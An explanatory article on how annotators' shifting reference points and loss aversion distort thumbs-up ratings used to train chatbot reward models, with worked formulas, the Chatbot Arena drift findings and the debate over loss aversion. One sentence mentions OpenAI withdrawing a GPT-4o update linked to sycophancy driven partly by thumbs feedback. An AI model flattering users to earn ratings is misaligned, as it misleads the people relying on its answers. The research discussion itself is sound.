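# How annotators' reference-dependent judgments distort binary feedback for alignment

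## What a thumbs rating records and what training assumes

Companies that run chatbots collect binary feedback, or yes-or-no judgments of single outputs, and train later versions partly on it. The best-known form is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula and gets one that works but comes with little explanation. If the chatbot botched this person's last five requests, each in a separate conversation, they are relieved to get a working formula and give it a thumbs-up. If the last five answers were instead excellent, with worked examples and warnings about pitfalls, the same formula seems thin by comparison and they give it a thumbs-down. The training data could then contain the same answer with two opposite labels and no record of the earlier requests.

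Most training methods treat a thumbs rating as a noisy measure of the answer's quality. Psychologists who study judgment offer a different account, in which people compare a thing with a reference point, such as the quality they expected or have just seen, and call it good if it is above that point and bad if it is below. If so, a thumbs rating depends on both the answer and the annotator's reference point. How far this applies to ratings of chatbot answers is an empirical question, and much of the relevant evidence comes from judgments of other things.

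### From a click to a reward

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 requested user feedback, most commonly through a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The products almost always requested negative feedback and much less often positive feedback. When the researchers tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, the users disagreed on whether the thumbs were for judging the text the AI had just generated or the whole feature.

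Other products collect a heart or another emoji. Paid annotators also give binary labels. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists yes-or-no responses as one annotation format, along with ranking several outputs and commenting in free text. An annotator might mark each output as harmful or harmless.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used reactions from users to train its chatbot. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to react with a heart. The researchers labelled a response 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not, so no reaction counted as negative feedback. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. They then trained a classifier, built on a small Llama model, to estimate the probability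 of a heart from the response, the user's prompt and up to ten earlier turns.

The classifier is trained to minimise binary cross-entropy. If it predicts a positive rating with probability p, the loss is −log p when the rating is positive and −log(1 − p) when it is negative. A prediction of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of about 0.1 if the rating is positive and 2.3 if it is negative. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of positive ratings among responses the classifier can't tell apart. If half the people who saw a spreadsheet formula rated it positively, the best prediction for it is 0.5, whatever their reasons.

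The finished classifier serves as a reward model, a model that scores outputs on the strength of past human judgments. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards outputs with high scores. At Meta a larger Llama model wrote four candidate responses to a prompt, and the researchers updated it towards the one that scored best. They did the same with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write the usual objective in a general form:

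average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The reference model is unrelated to a person's reference point.) OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process that uses many reward signals at once. One of them, based on ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, was part of the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew.

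Binary labels are not the usual diet of reward models, however. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

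The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When z is the difference between two answers' scores, equal scores mean each answer wins half the time, and a lead of 2 points gives the better one an 88% chance. The formula has no threshold. A rater in a demanding mood may think less of both answers, but if the mood lowers both scores by the same amount, the difference stays the same. The winner may still be poor, because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. A thumbs rating does judge an answer by itself, but it depends on a standard that comes from the rater.

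### A fixed threshold or a moving one

The assumption behind the simple classifier fits on one line:

P(thumbs-up | x, y) = σ(q(x, y) − τ)

Here q is the quality of the answer and τ is the threshold, the quality above which a rater is more likely than not to give a thumbs-up. An answer exactly at the threshold gets a thumbs-up half the time. The chance is 88% two points above the threshold and 12% two points below it.

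The labels determine only the difference between q and τ, not their separate values. This does no harm as long as τ is the same for every label, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the order of the responses. Meta's resampling shifts the scores by such a constant. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% adds about 4.7 to the log-odds of a heart for every response, so the best of four candidates stays the same.

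Papers seldom state the assumption, but it shows in their design choices. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the language model itself as the classifier, without a separate reward model, using thumbs-up as 1 and thumbs-down as 0. Their loss subtracts a shift, δ, from every reward. This shift is the midpoint between the average reward of the thumbs-up answers and that of the thumbs-down answers. It changes during training, but at any moment it is the same for all prompts and raters. They introduced it to tighten a mathematical bound and make no claim about psychology, but it takes the place of a fixed threshold in the formula. Their simulated ratings also use a fixed threshold, since the researchers took answers that already had helpfulness scores and counted a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down.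 Such an experiment can compare training methods, but it cannot test the effect of a moving cut-off.

Work on pairwise labels makes a similar assumption. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes more generally that each person has a preference about a response, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when people disagree. They argue that this is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many tasks with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions. This is consistent with the formula, since a threshold that shifts by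 one point will rarely change the label of an answer five points above it, so any problem would mainly affect middling answers near the threshold.

Developers do not often check these assumptions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most methodology sections in the field's major papers gave no statistics on agreement between annotators. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested more directly whether preferences are stable by secretly swapping people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. Inattention could explain part of that, and participants were comparing texts rather than giving a thumbs rating. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that raters are reporting opinions they had already settled on.

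The rival model changes one symbol:

P(thumbs-up | x, y, rater i, moment t) = σ(q(x, y) − τ(i, t))

The threshold varies by rater and by moment, and it can depend on what the rater expected, the last few items and the setting. If the spreadsheet formula has a quality of 6, the chance of a thumbs-up is 88% when five botched answers have lowered the threshold to 4, and 12% when five excellent ones have raised it to 8. A classifier with no information about the history will predict about 50% if both situations are equally common.

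Meta's classifier receives up to ten earlier turns, so in principle it could learn that users are harder to please after a conversation starts well. It has no access to the user's conversations from last week, their experience with a rival chatbot that morning, or the publicity around a new release.

The example assumes contrast, in which a judgment moves away from the preceding item. Judgments can also show assimilation and move towards the preceding item, so that an average answer is rated higher after a good one. The rival formula allows for both, and we can learn which occurs, and when, only from data.

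### The value function of prospect theory

The best-known formal account of reference points is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first set out in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory's value function the form that later authors usually quote. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀, the value v a person places on the outcome is:

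v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at or above z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, z₀, whereas older theory assumed they value their final wealth. When the exponent α is below 1, sensitivity diminishes, so each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before. The parameter λ represents loss aversion, the extra weight people give a loss compared with an equal gain.

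The two researchers estimated the function from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, several days apart, the students chose between gambles and sure sums of money. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With those values, a gain of $10 is worth 7.6 units and a loss of $10 is worth −17.1, while a further $10 on top of a gain of $100 adds only about 5. Losses also outweigh gains in the raw choices, without any curve-fitting. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. Later researchers dispute how large λ is and how widely it applies.

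None of this involved rating text. Applying the function to chatbots means replacing dollars with answer quality, which has no agreed unit, and the reference point of zero dollars with an expectation that nobody has measured. The number 2.25 in particular should not be applied to chatbots without new evidence.

Loss aversion is also hard to detect in thumbs ratings. If a rater clicks up whenever v is positive and down whenever it is negative, λ makes no difference, because a shortfall worth −1 and a shortfall worth −2.25 both produce a thumbs-down. Only the reference point decides the label. λ can matter if the rater adds up several aspects of an answer. An answer that is one point clearer than expected but one point less accurate would score 0 if gains and losses counted equally, but it scores 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 under the 1992 value of λ. Strength of feeling may also decide whether a user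 clicks, in which case loss aversion would produce more negative clicks without changing anyone's opinion of any answer.

### What else could change the label

These are three separate claims about raters. The first is that their threshold follows expectation and recent experience, the second is that shortfalls weigh more than equal gains, and the third is that their judgments show order effects, which are changes that come from an item's position or from what preceded it. The claims overlap, since a moving reference point can cause an order effect, but so can fatigue or a feeling that a "no" is due after a string of "yes" ratings. A reference point can also move without a sequence, as when an advertisement raises hopes.

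Much of the noise in real feedback has more ordinary causes, such as people's inconsistency. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated some gambles in a later session, the cash values the students placed on the same gamble correlated at only 0.55 on average between sessions. Random error like this goes in both directions and averages out as labels accumulate, but the bias from a shift in the threshold need not. If most users spent the past month with a better chatbot, collecting a million labels instead of a thousand will not reduce that bias.

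Selection bias is a bigger problem in data from products, because the outputs people choose to rate differ from the rest. When users heart only one message in a thousand, most of the signal comes from their decision to react at all. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so its thumbs-up data comes mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly from coding prompts. They correct for this by reweighting the thumbs-down examples by type of prompt. This would not correct a shift in the threshold that affected all prompts equally.

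Annotators can also honestly disagree about what makes an answer good. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, and each may apply their own reading consistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly describes a detailed answer that pleases one user but seems too long to another. Thresholds can differ between people even if each person's threshold stays fixed. To show that a threshold moves, a researcher has to find that the same person, or two randomly formed groups, judged the same answer differently.

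The cleanest test gives all annotators the same target answers, requires them to rate every one so that they can't select, and randomly assigns them to see either good or poor answers first. Any difference between the groups is then an order effect, not a result of selection or differences in taste. To trace it to a reference point, the researcher must also measure what annotators expected, or change their expectations while keeping the sequence the same. Testing for loss aversion requires the most, because it needs answers that are equal distances above and below the expected level, and therefore a scale on which those distances are meaningful.

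## How a moving reference point changes the learned reward

How much harm a moving threshold does depends mostly on whether it moves in step with the answers. A small extension of the earlier formula shows why:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(k(u − c))

Here u is the quality of an answer and c is the rater's threshold at that moment (q and τ in the earlier formulas). The new parameter k is the rater's sensitivity. An answer half a point above the threshold gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time at k = 2 and 99% of the time at k = 10. The examples below use k = 2 and invented qualities and thresholds to illustrate the arithmetic.

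### Thresholds that vary independently of the answer

Take two answers to the same prompt, A with a quality of 1.0 and B with a quality of 0.5. Some raters are demanding (c = 1.2) and others are lenient (c = 0.2). If each group supplies half the ratings of each answer, the thumbs-up rates are:

| | Demanding raters | Lenient raters | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (u = 1.0) | 40% | 83% | 62% |
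| Answer B (u = 0.5) | 20% | 65% | 42% |

A reward model with no information about the raters learns the combined rates in the last column. It correctly ranks A above B, but it underestimates the gap. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), those rates are 0.475 for A and −0.316 for B, a gap of 0.79. Within either group of raters, demanding or lenient, the gap is 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.0.

The order stays the same because A is more likely than B to get a thumbs-up at every threshold. A therefore also has a higher average thumbs-up rate over any mix of thresholds, as long as both answers get the same mix. The same holds if raters differ in sensitivity.

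Statisticians know this compression from medical trials, where patients differ in their starting condition much as raters differ in their thresholds. Jansen, Beunckens and colleagues, in *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data*, give an approximation for the case where the differences follow a bell curve. Translated to ratings, with s as the standard deviation of the thresholds, every gap shrinks by a factor of about

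1/√(1 + 0.35k²s²)

At k = 2, a standard deviation of half a point in the reference point shrinks a gap of 1.0 to 0.86, and one of two points shrinks it to 0.39.

The thresholds in the table also have a standard deviation of half a point, yet they shrink the gap further, to 0.79, because A and B both lie between the two thresholds, where demanding and lenient raters disagree most. Two answers with qualities of 3.0 and 2.5 are well above both thresholds and keep a gap of 0.99. *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models* (2018) makes the general point that an effect which is constant within each group can vary in size once the groups are merged. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) reviews an exception, a family called bridge distributions for which the shrinkage is exactly the same everywhere, but nothing suggests that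 raters' thresholds follow one.

The effect of compression depends on how the developer uses the scores. Picking the best of four candidates requires only their order, so compression doesn't change the choice. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that such training ideally produces a model that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 1.0 multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A rather than B by 7.4, while a gap of 0.79 multiplies them by 4.9. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but not as far. A developer could lower β to compensate, but because the compression is uneven, no single value of β would correct every gap.

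All this assumes many ratings per answer. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers the opposite extreme, in which two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each, and the reviewers' personal scales are unknown. If the more lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, that paper can easily score higher. In the thumbs example, with one rating per answer from a randomly chosen rater, A gets the only thumbs-up 36% of the time and B gets it 16% of the time. In the remaining 48%, both answers get the same label.

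### Thresholds that rise with the answer

Now suppose that only demanding raters judge A and only lenient raters judge B. A gets 40% thumbs-up and B gets 65%, so the reward model learns that the worse answer is better. The learned gap is now

k(u_A − u_B) − k(c_A − c_B) = 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0

The order reverses whenever the difference in thresholds is larger than the difference in quality. It can reverse even when both demanding and lenient raters rate each answer. In this example, the two answers tie when 72% of A's ratings come from demanding raters and 72% of B's come from lenient ones, and B ranks higher when both shares are above 72%.

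Time is one plausible source of such a correlation, since newer models give better answers and are rated later, when people may expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found signs of rising standards on Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and can pick the better one, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The researchers assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the voter's threshold. They analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period.

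In their model, such a rise could come from a higher threshold, closer scrutiny that exposes more flaws, or answers that got worse for outside reasons such as harder prompts. The outside changes they could measure did not explain the rise. The other two causes are hard to tell apart because closer scrutiny lowers perceived u and a higher threshold raises c, and both reduce u − c. Either way, the same label means something different in 2023 and in 2024. A developer who pools old labels for an old model with new labels for its successor would underestimate the improvement.

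Standards can also loosen. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people scored research ideas in two waves. Between the waves, the researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to the first wave's scores and used it to select new AI-generated ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but a human-written idea that appeared unchanged in both waves gained 0.44 points, so the improvement disappeared after correcting for the drift. These were numerical scores for research ideas, but looser standards could also raise a thumbs-up rate without any improvement in the responses.

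A product can also raise the standard its own answers are judged by. Suppose users compare each answer with what that chatbot usually gives them, and typical quality is 0 for one chatbot and 2 for another. An answer of quality 0.5 from the weaker chatbot gets 73% thumbs-up, while an answer of quality 1.5 from the stronger one gets 27%. The ratings still rank each chatbot's answers correctly, but they can't be used to compare the two chatbots. The overall figures on Chatbot Arena resemble this pattern. According to Chen and colleagues, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% in the earlier month and 20.6% in the later one.

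A threshold that depends only on the prompt is less of a problem. If people are stricter about code than about poems, every answer to a coding prompt loses the same amount on the log-odds scale. The formula from Ethayarajh and colleagues implies that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which model is ideal. In practice, though, a reward model may learn little more than to recognise the type of prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a deployed chatbot, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so its reward models could predict ratings by detecting the task instead of assessing the answer. They also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. That helps to predict a rating but not to choose between two replies to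 the same message, because both follow the same turns.

### What a pairwise comparison cancels

When one rater compares A and B at the same moment, the threshold drops out:

σ(k(u_A − c) − k(u_B − c)) = σ(k(u_A − u_B))

Demanding and lenient raters now both choose A 73% of the time. The Arena votes are broadly consistent with this. Over the first eight months of 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend. That share could have changed, since Chen and colleagues point out that a higher threshold leaves fewer contests with a winner, and the share stays constant only if the removed contests resemble the rest.

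Thumbs ratings can get the same benefit if one rater judges both answers at the same threshold and we keep only the pairs where exactly one answer got a thumbs-up. In those pairs, the odds that A got it are exp(k(u_A − u_B)) to 1, whatever the threshold. In the example, A gets the thumbs-up in 73% of the remaining pairs, which recovers the full gap of 1.0, but 58% of the original pairs are discarded. Medical researchers use the same method, conditional logistic regression, to compare twins. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies, with Binary Exposures* (2012) warns that the method requires a logistic model and fails if the factor shared by the pair interacts with the one being studied.

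Suppose 40% of raters are used to a chatbot that cites its sources, so they find uncited answers poor and prefer a cited answer by 2 points. The other 60% don't care about citations and prefer the uncited answer by 0.2 points because it is slightly better written. If all raters pick the answer they prefer, the uncited answer wins 60% of the comparisons, although the cited one is better by 0.68 points on average. The reference point doesn't cancel because it affects only the uncited answer.

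Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse the general form of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the standard method ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking matches the ranking by average quality if the hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, and no method can always recover the ranking by average quality from comparisons alone.

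A comparison also loses some of its advantage when the answers appear one after the other. In an experiment in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), crowdworkers scored one response at a time and then said whether they preferred it to the previous one. They preferred the current response 70% of the time. The expected rate would be about 50% if order were unrelated to quality, so position probably influenced these comparisons too.

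Comparisons remove the threshold, but they contain no information about whether either answer is good enough. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. If the reward model also estimates how much opinions of each answer vary, the scale of the rewards is arbitrary too. The paper proves that two yes-or-no labels per answer solve both problems, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for a high bar. For example, if 84% of opinions put an answer above a bar at 0 and 50% put it above a bar at 1, a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fits.

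This solution requires the bars to stay fixed. Fang and colleagues set theirs at chosen percentiles of scores from existing reward models or from judges that included language models. Human raters' bars might be less steady. If both bars rose by half a point without the developer noticing, the developer would underestimate the quality of every answer by half a point but still estimate the spread of opinion correctly.

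### Where loss aversion could appear

When a rater judges a single aspect of an answer, λ affects only the size of the reaction, not the label. But when an answer is better than expected in one way and worse in another, λ can change the sign of the reaction. Suppose value is linear, and an answer exceeds expectations by 1.0 on accuracy but falls short by 0.6 on warmth. With λ = 1, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4, a thumbs-up. With λ = 2.25, it is 1.0 − 2.25 × 0.6 = −0.35, a thumbs-down. A reward model trained on such labels would steer the chatbot away from a trade-off that raters would approve of if they weighed gains and losses equally.

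Still, one thumbs-down of this kind is not evidence of loss aversion, because a rater with λ = 1 who demands a total of at least 0.5 would give the same label. A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the size of the gain. With λ = 2.25, a rater accepts a loss of up to 0.44 in return for a gain of 1, and up to 0.89 in return for a gain of 2. The rater with λ = 1 accepts losses of up to 0.5 and 1.5 for the same gains. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which tests language models as if they were human participants, notes a similar requirement in experiments on money, where λ measures loss aversion only when a possible gain is set against a possible loss. The models' choices between gambles were close to neutral even though their ratings were asymmetric between gains and losses.

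An adjustable reference point also makes the theory hard to reject. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) tested whether people's choices between lotteries followed a few simple rules more closely than standard models predict. The test rejected cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of the theory, for 14% of 139 people. For a model that used whichever of six reference points fit each person best, the rate was only 1.4%. That could mean that people really have different reference points, but part of the improvement may come from the model's flexibility.

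Because of loss aversion, a pairwise comparison also doesn't always cancel the effect of the rater's reference point, even when the rater applies the same one to both answers. Suppose answer A is more accurate than answer B by 1.0 and less warm by 0.6. If the rater expects little of either quality, both answers consist entirely of gains and A wins by 0.4. If the rater is used to answers like B, A's lower warmth counts as a loss, so A scores −0.35 against B's 0 and B wins.

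Users' expectations can also distort the ratings by affecting who clicks. Suppose an answer is one point better than half its users expected and one point worse than the other half expected, and that users click in proportion to the strength of their reaction. With λ = 2.25, disappointed users click 2.25 times as often, so only 31% of the ratings are thumbs-up. The developer could not distinguish this from a higher threshold using the ratings alone.

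Loss aversion would also affect the ratings if randomness entered after the rater had valued the answer. The rater might misclick or hesitate, for instance, with a probability that depends on how strongly they feel. The formula is then

P(thumbs-up) = σ(k × v(u − c))

where v is the value function, again without curvature. At k = 2, an answer half a point above expectations gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time for any λ. One that is half a point below gets a thumbs-up 27% of the time if λ = 1 but only 10% of the time if λ = 2.25. A chatbot that alternates between the two would average 41% under loss aversion, while a steady chatbot of the same average quality would get 50%. Training on these ratings would therefore reward consistency. But if the randomness came earlier, because the rater misjudged the quality and then clicked according to the sign, λ would drop out again.

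A lopsided curve would not prove loss aversion, because quality has no natural unit. Stretching the lower half of the quality scale by a factor of 2.25 would produce the same curve without loss aversion (λ = 1). Changing what people expect while showing them the same answers could help separate the two explanations, since a bend caused by loss aversion would move with the expectation, while one caused by the quality scale would stay in place.

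### Approval votes with a rising anchor

In the examples so far, the threshold was given. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, derive it from what a person has already seen. They study elections in which voters approve as many options as they like, a format similar to thumbs ratings. Each voter has a private ranking of the options and a cut-off for what is acceptable. Voters see the options one at a time and approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than every earlier one. The reference point is therefore the best option seen so far, so it can only rise, and voters cannot withdraw approvals they have already given.

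This rule can produce ballots that contradict the voter's preferences. Suppose a voter finds x, y and z all acceptable, ranks them in that order, and sees them in the order z, x, y. They approve z because it comes first and x because it is better than z, but they reject y because it is worse than x, which they have already seen. The ballot wrongly suggests that they prefer z to y.

The order can also change which project wins. In the paper's example, five voters find two projects acceptable, but two voters prefer a and three prefer b. If each voter sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and b wins by three votes to two. If everyone sees a first, the two who prefer a approve only a and the other three approve both, so a wins by five votes to three with the same voter preferences.

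Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that the order of presentation can change the result under every approval-based voting rule, except rules that give the same result however people vote. Under any other rule, there must be a situation in which changing one voter's ballot changes the result. They construct preferences for this voter, and two orders of presentation, that lead the voter to cast the two different ballots, so one susceptible voter is enough to change the result.

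The theorem proves only that a harmful order exists for some set of voters, and such orders may be rare. An option's approvals always lie between the number of voters who rank it first and the number who find it acceptable, so an option wins in every order if more voters rank it first than find any single rival acceptable. Large differences in quality therefore protect against anchoring in this model, much as an answer far above every threshold is safe in the logistic model.

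Training data also differs from an election because it averages over many judgments, and usually nobody chooses the order to favour a particular answer. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou deliberately study the worst case, reasoning that an election may need to be robust every time, not only on average. They also show that under approval voting, if an organiser knows nothing about the voters, no order is guaranteed to serve the organiser's aims at least as well as every other order.

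If the options appear in random order, a voter in this model approves their second choice only if it appears before their first, which happens half the time. They approve their third choice only if it appears before both better options, which happens a third of the time. In general, they approve an acceptable option in place j of their ranking with probability 1/j. In the five-voter example, b then gets an average of 3 + 2 × ½ = 4 approvals and a gets 2 + 3 × ½ = 3.5, so the majority's favourite leads again. However, approval rates differ little near the bottom of a long ranking, by only about one percentage point between the ninth and tenth choices.

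Adding raters does not have the same effect as varying the order. If a million people had the same mix of preferences as the five voters and all saw option a first, a would get 100% approval and b 60%. An annotation tool that always shows one model's answer first could cause this.

The model also simplifies real behavior. Its voters never forget a good option, never click at random and never show assimilation. They judge options for a single decision, whereas a chatbot user may ask about a spreadsheet and then about a recipe. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou leave open whether one could recover people's underlying preferences from their approvals and the order in which they saw the options. For thumbs ratings, that would require a record of what each rater had seen before.

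## Experiments on reference points and loss aversion

The calculations so far assumed that people judge against a reference point, and some used a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25. Both the assumption and the value come from experiments, mostly on choices between sums of money. Researchers have found signs of reference points in many settings, but they disagree about what determines them, and they disagree much more about loss aversion.

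### Where the figure of 2.25 comes from

Most of the gambles that Tversky and Kahneman showed their 25 students contained only gains or only losses. λ can't be estimated from those gambles, so the estimate rests on a few problems that set a gain against a loss. In four of them, the researchers offered an even chance of losing a fixed sum or winning x, and varied x to find the smallest win that a student would accept. The median answers, such as $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for a loss of $50 and $280 for a loss of $150, were all about twice the loss.

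Other problems tested whether zero made the difference. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning x. The median student wanted x to be $112, which is $62 of extra gain for $30 of extra loss, a ratio of 2.07. The researchers then added $70 to every fixed sum, so that the first gamble paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or x. With no possible losses, the median student wanted only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for $30 less in the worse one, a ratio of 0.97. A general reluctance to bet can't explain the drop, because both options were gambles. In a second pair of problems, the ratio fell less, from 2.01 to 1.35. All of these choices were hypothetical, and the students got the same fee whatever they chose.

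### Why two averages of λ differ

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. They put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated only 1.31 in a 2018 analysis, in which six of the 19 studies showed significant loss aversion.

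The two teams looked at different evidence. Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical paper that estimated λ, including studies of stock prices and television game shows, and took the estimates as published. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart wanted raw data to reanalyse with a single model. This restricted them to published experiments on gambles that mix gains with losses, which left 17 articles.

Estimates of λ also depend on whether researchers report the mean or the median. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) gives the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and another who does the opposite. Their λs are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and suggest loss aversion where on balance there is none. Real estimates are skewed in the same way. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues found both a mean and a median across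 individuals, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. The median of all the published estimates was 1.69. Unpublished papers gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones, although that gap could be chance. The typical participant's λ is therefore probably closer to 1.7 than to 2.25, if these experiments measure loss aversion at all.

### The critics and the defence

Some critics doubt that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews the arguments associated with the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker. Much of the classic evidence is the endowment effect, in which people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, and a general preference for the status quo. Inertia could produce both, because people with no strong preference tend to leave things as they are. Pryor, Perfors and Howe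 (2018), in *Reversing the endowment effect*, gave people an undesirable item and found that they tended to swap it for an equally undesirable one. Some researchers have taken this reversal as evidence that loss aversion does not cause the endowment effect.

Gambles have a similar problem, since turning down a bet usually means keeping things as they are. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists six design features that make apparent loss aversion more likely, including presenting the safe option as the status quo and using large numbers.

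Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion in 2020, arguing that its strength varies with conditions but that it exists even for small sums. In one of their tasks, people accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses that could win them €6 or lose them an amount that rose from €2 to €7. The mean λ was above 1 in all their studies of lotteries and investments, and above 2.25 in most. Zeif and Yechiam replied that the lists of bets biased the result. In one list, the possible win was always $100 while the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100, so the losses never exceeded the win. They calculated that someone answering at random would get an average λ of 3.47.

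They then ran the tasks themselves. With the original lists, 400 online participants looked loss-averse, and only 23% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. The order of the losses contributed to this, since λ averaged 1.59 when they rose steadily and 1.32 when they came in random order. Next the researchers used losses from $4 to $8, centred on the $6 gain, and randomised the order for everyone. Among 401 new participants, 51% accepted the even bet and λ averaged 0.92. Over five such studies, with 2,001 people, loss aversion was absent for small amounts, barely visible when losses averaged $40 (λ = 1.16) and clear at $100 (λ = 1.54).

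The jump from 23% to 51% for the same bet comes from comparing two separate studies, and half of the second group chose between the bet and getting nothing instead of clicking "accept" or "reject". An experiment that randomly assigns people to different lists gives a cleaner comparison.

### A λ that depends on the list

Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, ran such an experiment. They randomly assigned 358 online participants to one of four sets of 64 bets, each an even chance of a gain or a loss. Gains went up to $20 or $40, and so did losses. The median λ in each group was:

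| | Gains up to $20 | Gains up to $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses up to $20 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Losses up to $40 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Only the people who saw large gains and small losses looked loss-averse, and earlier researchers had often used lists with similar ranges. In an exact repeat, the loss-aversion estimate was 1.59 for those ranges and 0.81 for small gains and large losses. The estimates were 1.81 and 0.93 in a laboratory version where 88 participants could win or lose real money.

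Walasek and Stewart had predicted the pattern from decision by sampling, a theory in which people value an amount by its rank among similar amounts they remember. If losses run up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss and a $20 gain both rank halfway up their lists, so they feel equally large. A researcher who fits prospect theory to the choices then gets a λ of 2, even though the participant has no built-in aversion to losses.

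André and de Langhe (2020) challenged the conclusion about λ in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*. They objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different bets in different groups, so the bets themselves could have produced the differences. When André and de Langhe used only the bets that all groups had seen, λ no longer differed. Walasek and Stewart conceded this point in a reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, but found that the groups had accepted the shared bets at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They also found that λ is an unstable measure. When they split a large set of choices in half at random, people's rank by λ in one half had no relation to their rank in the other.

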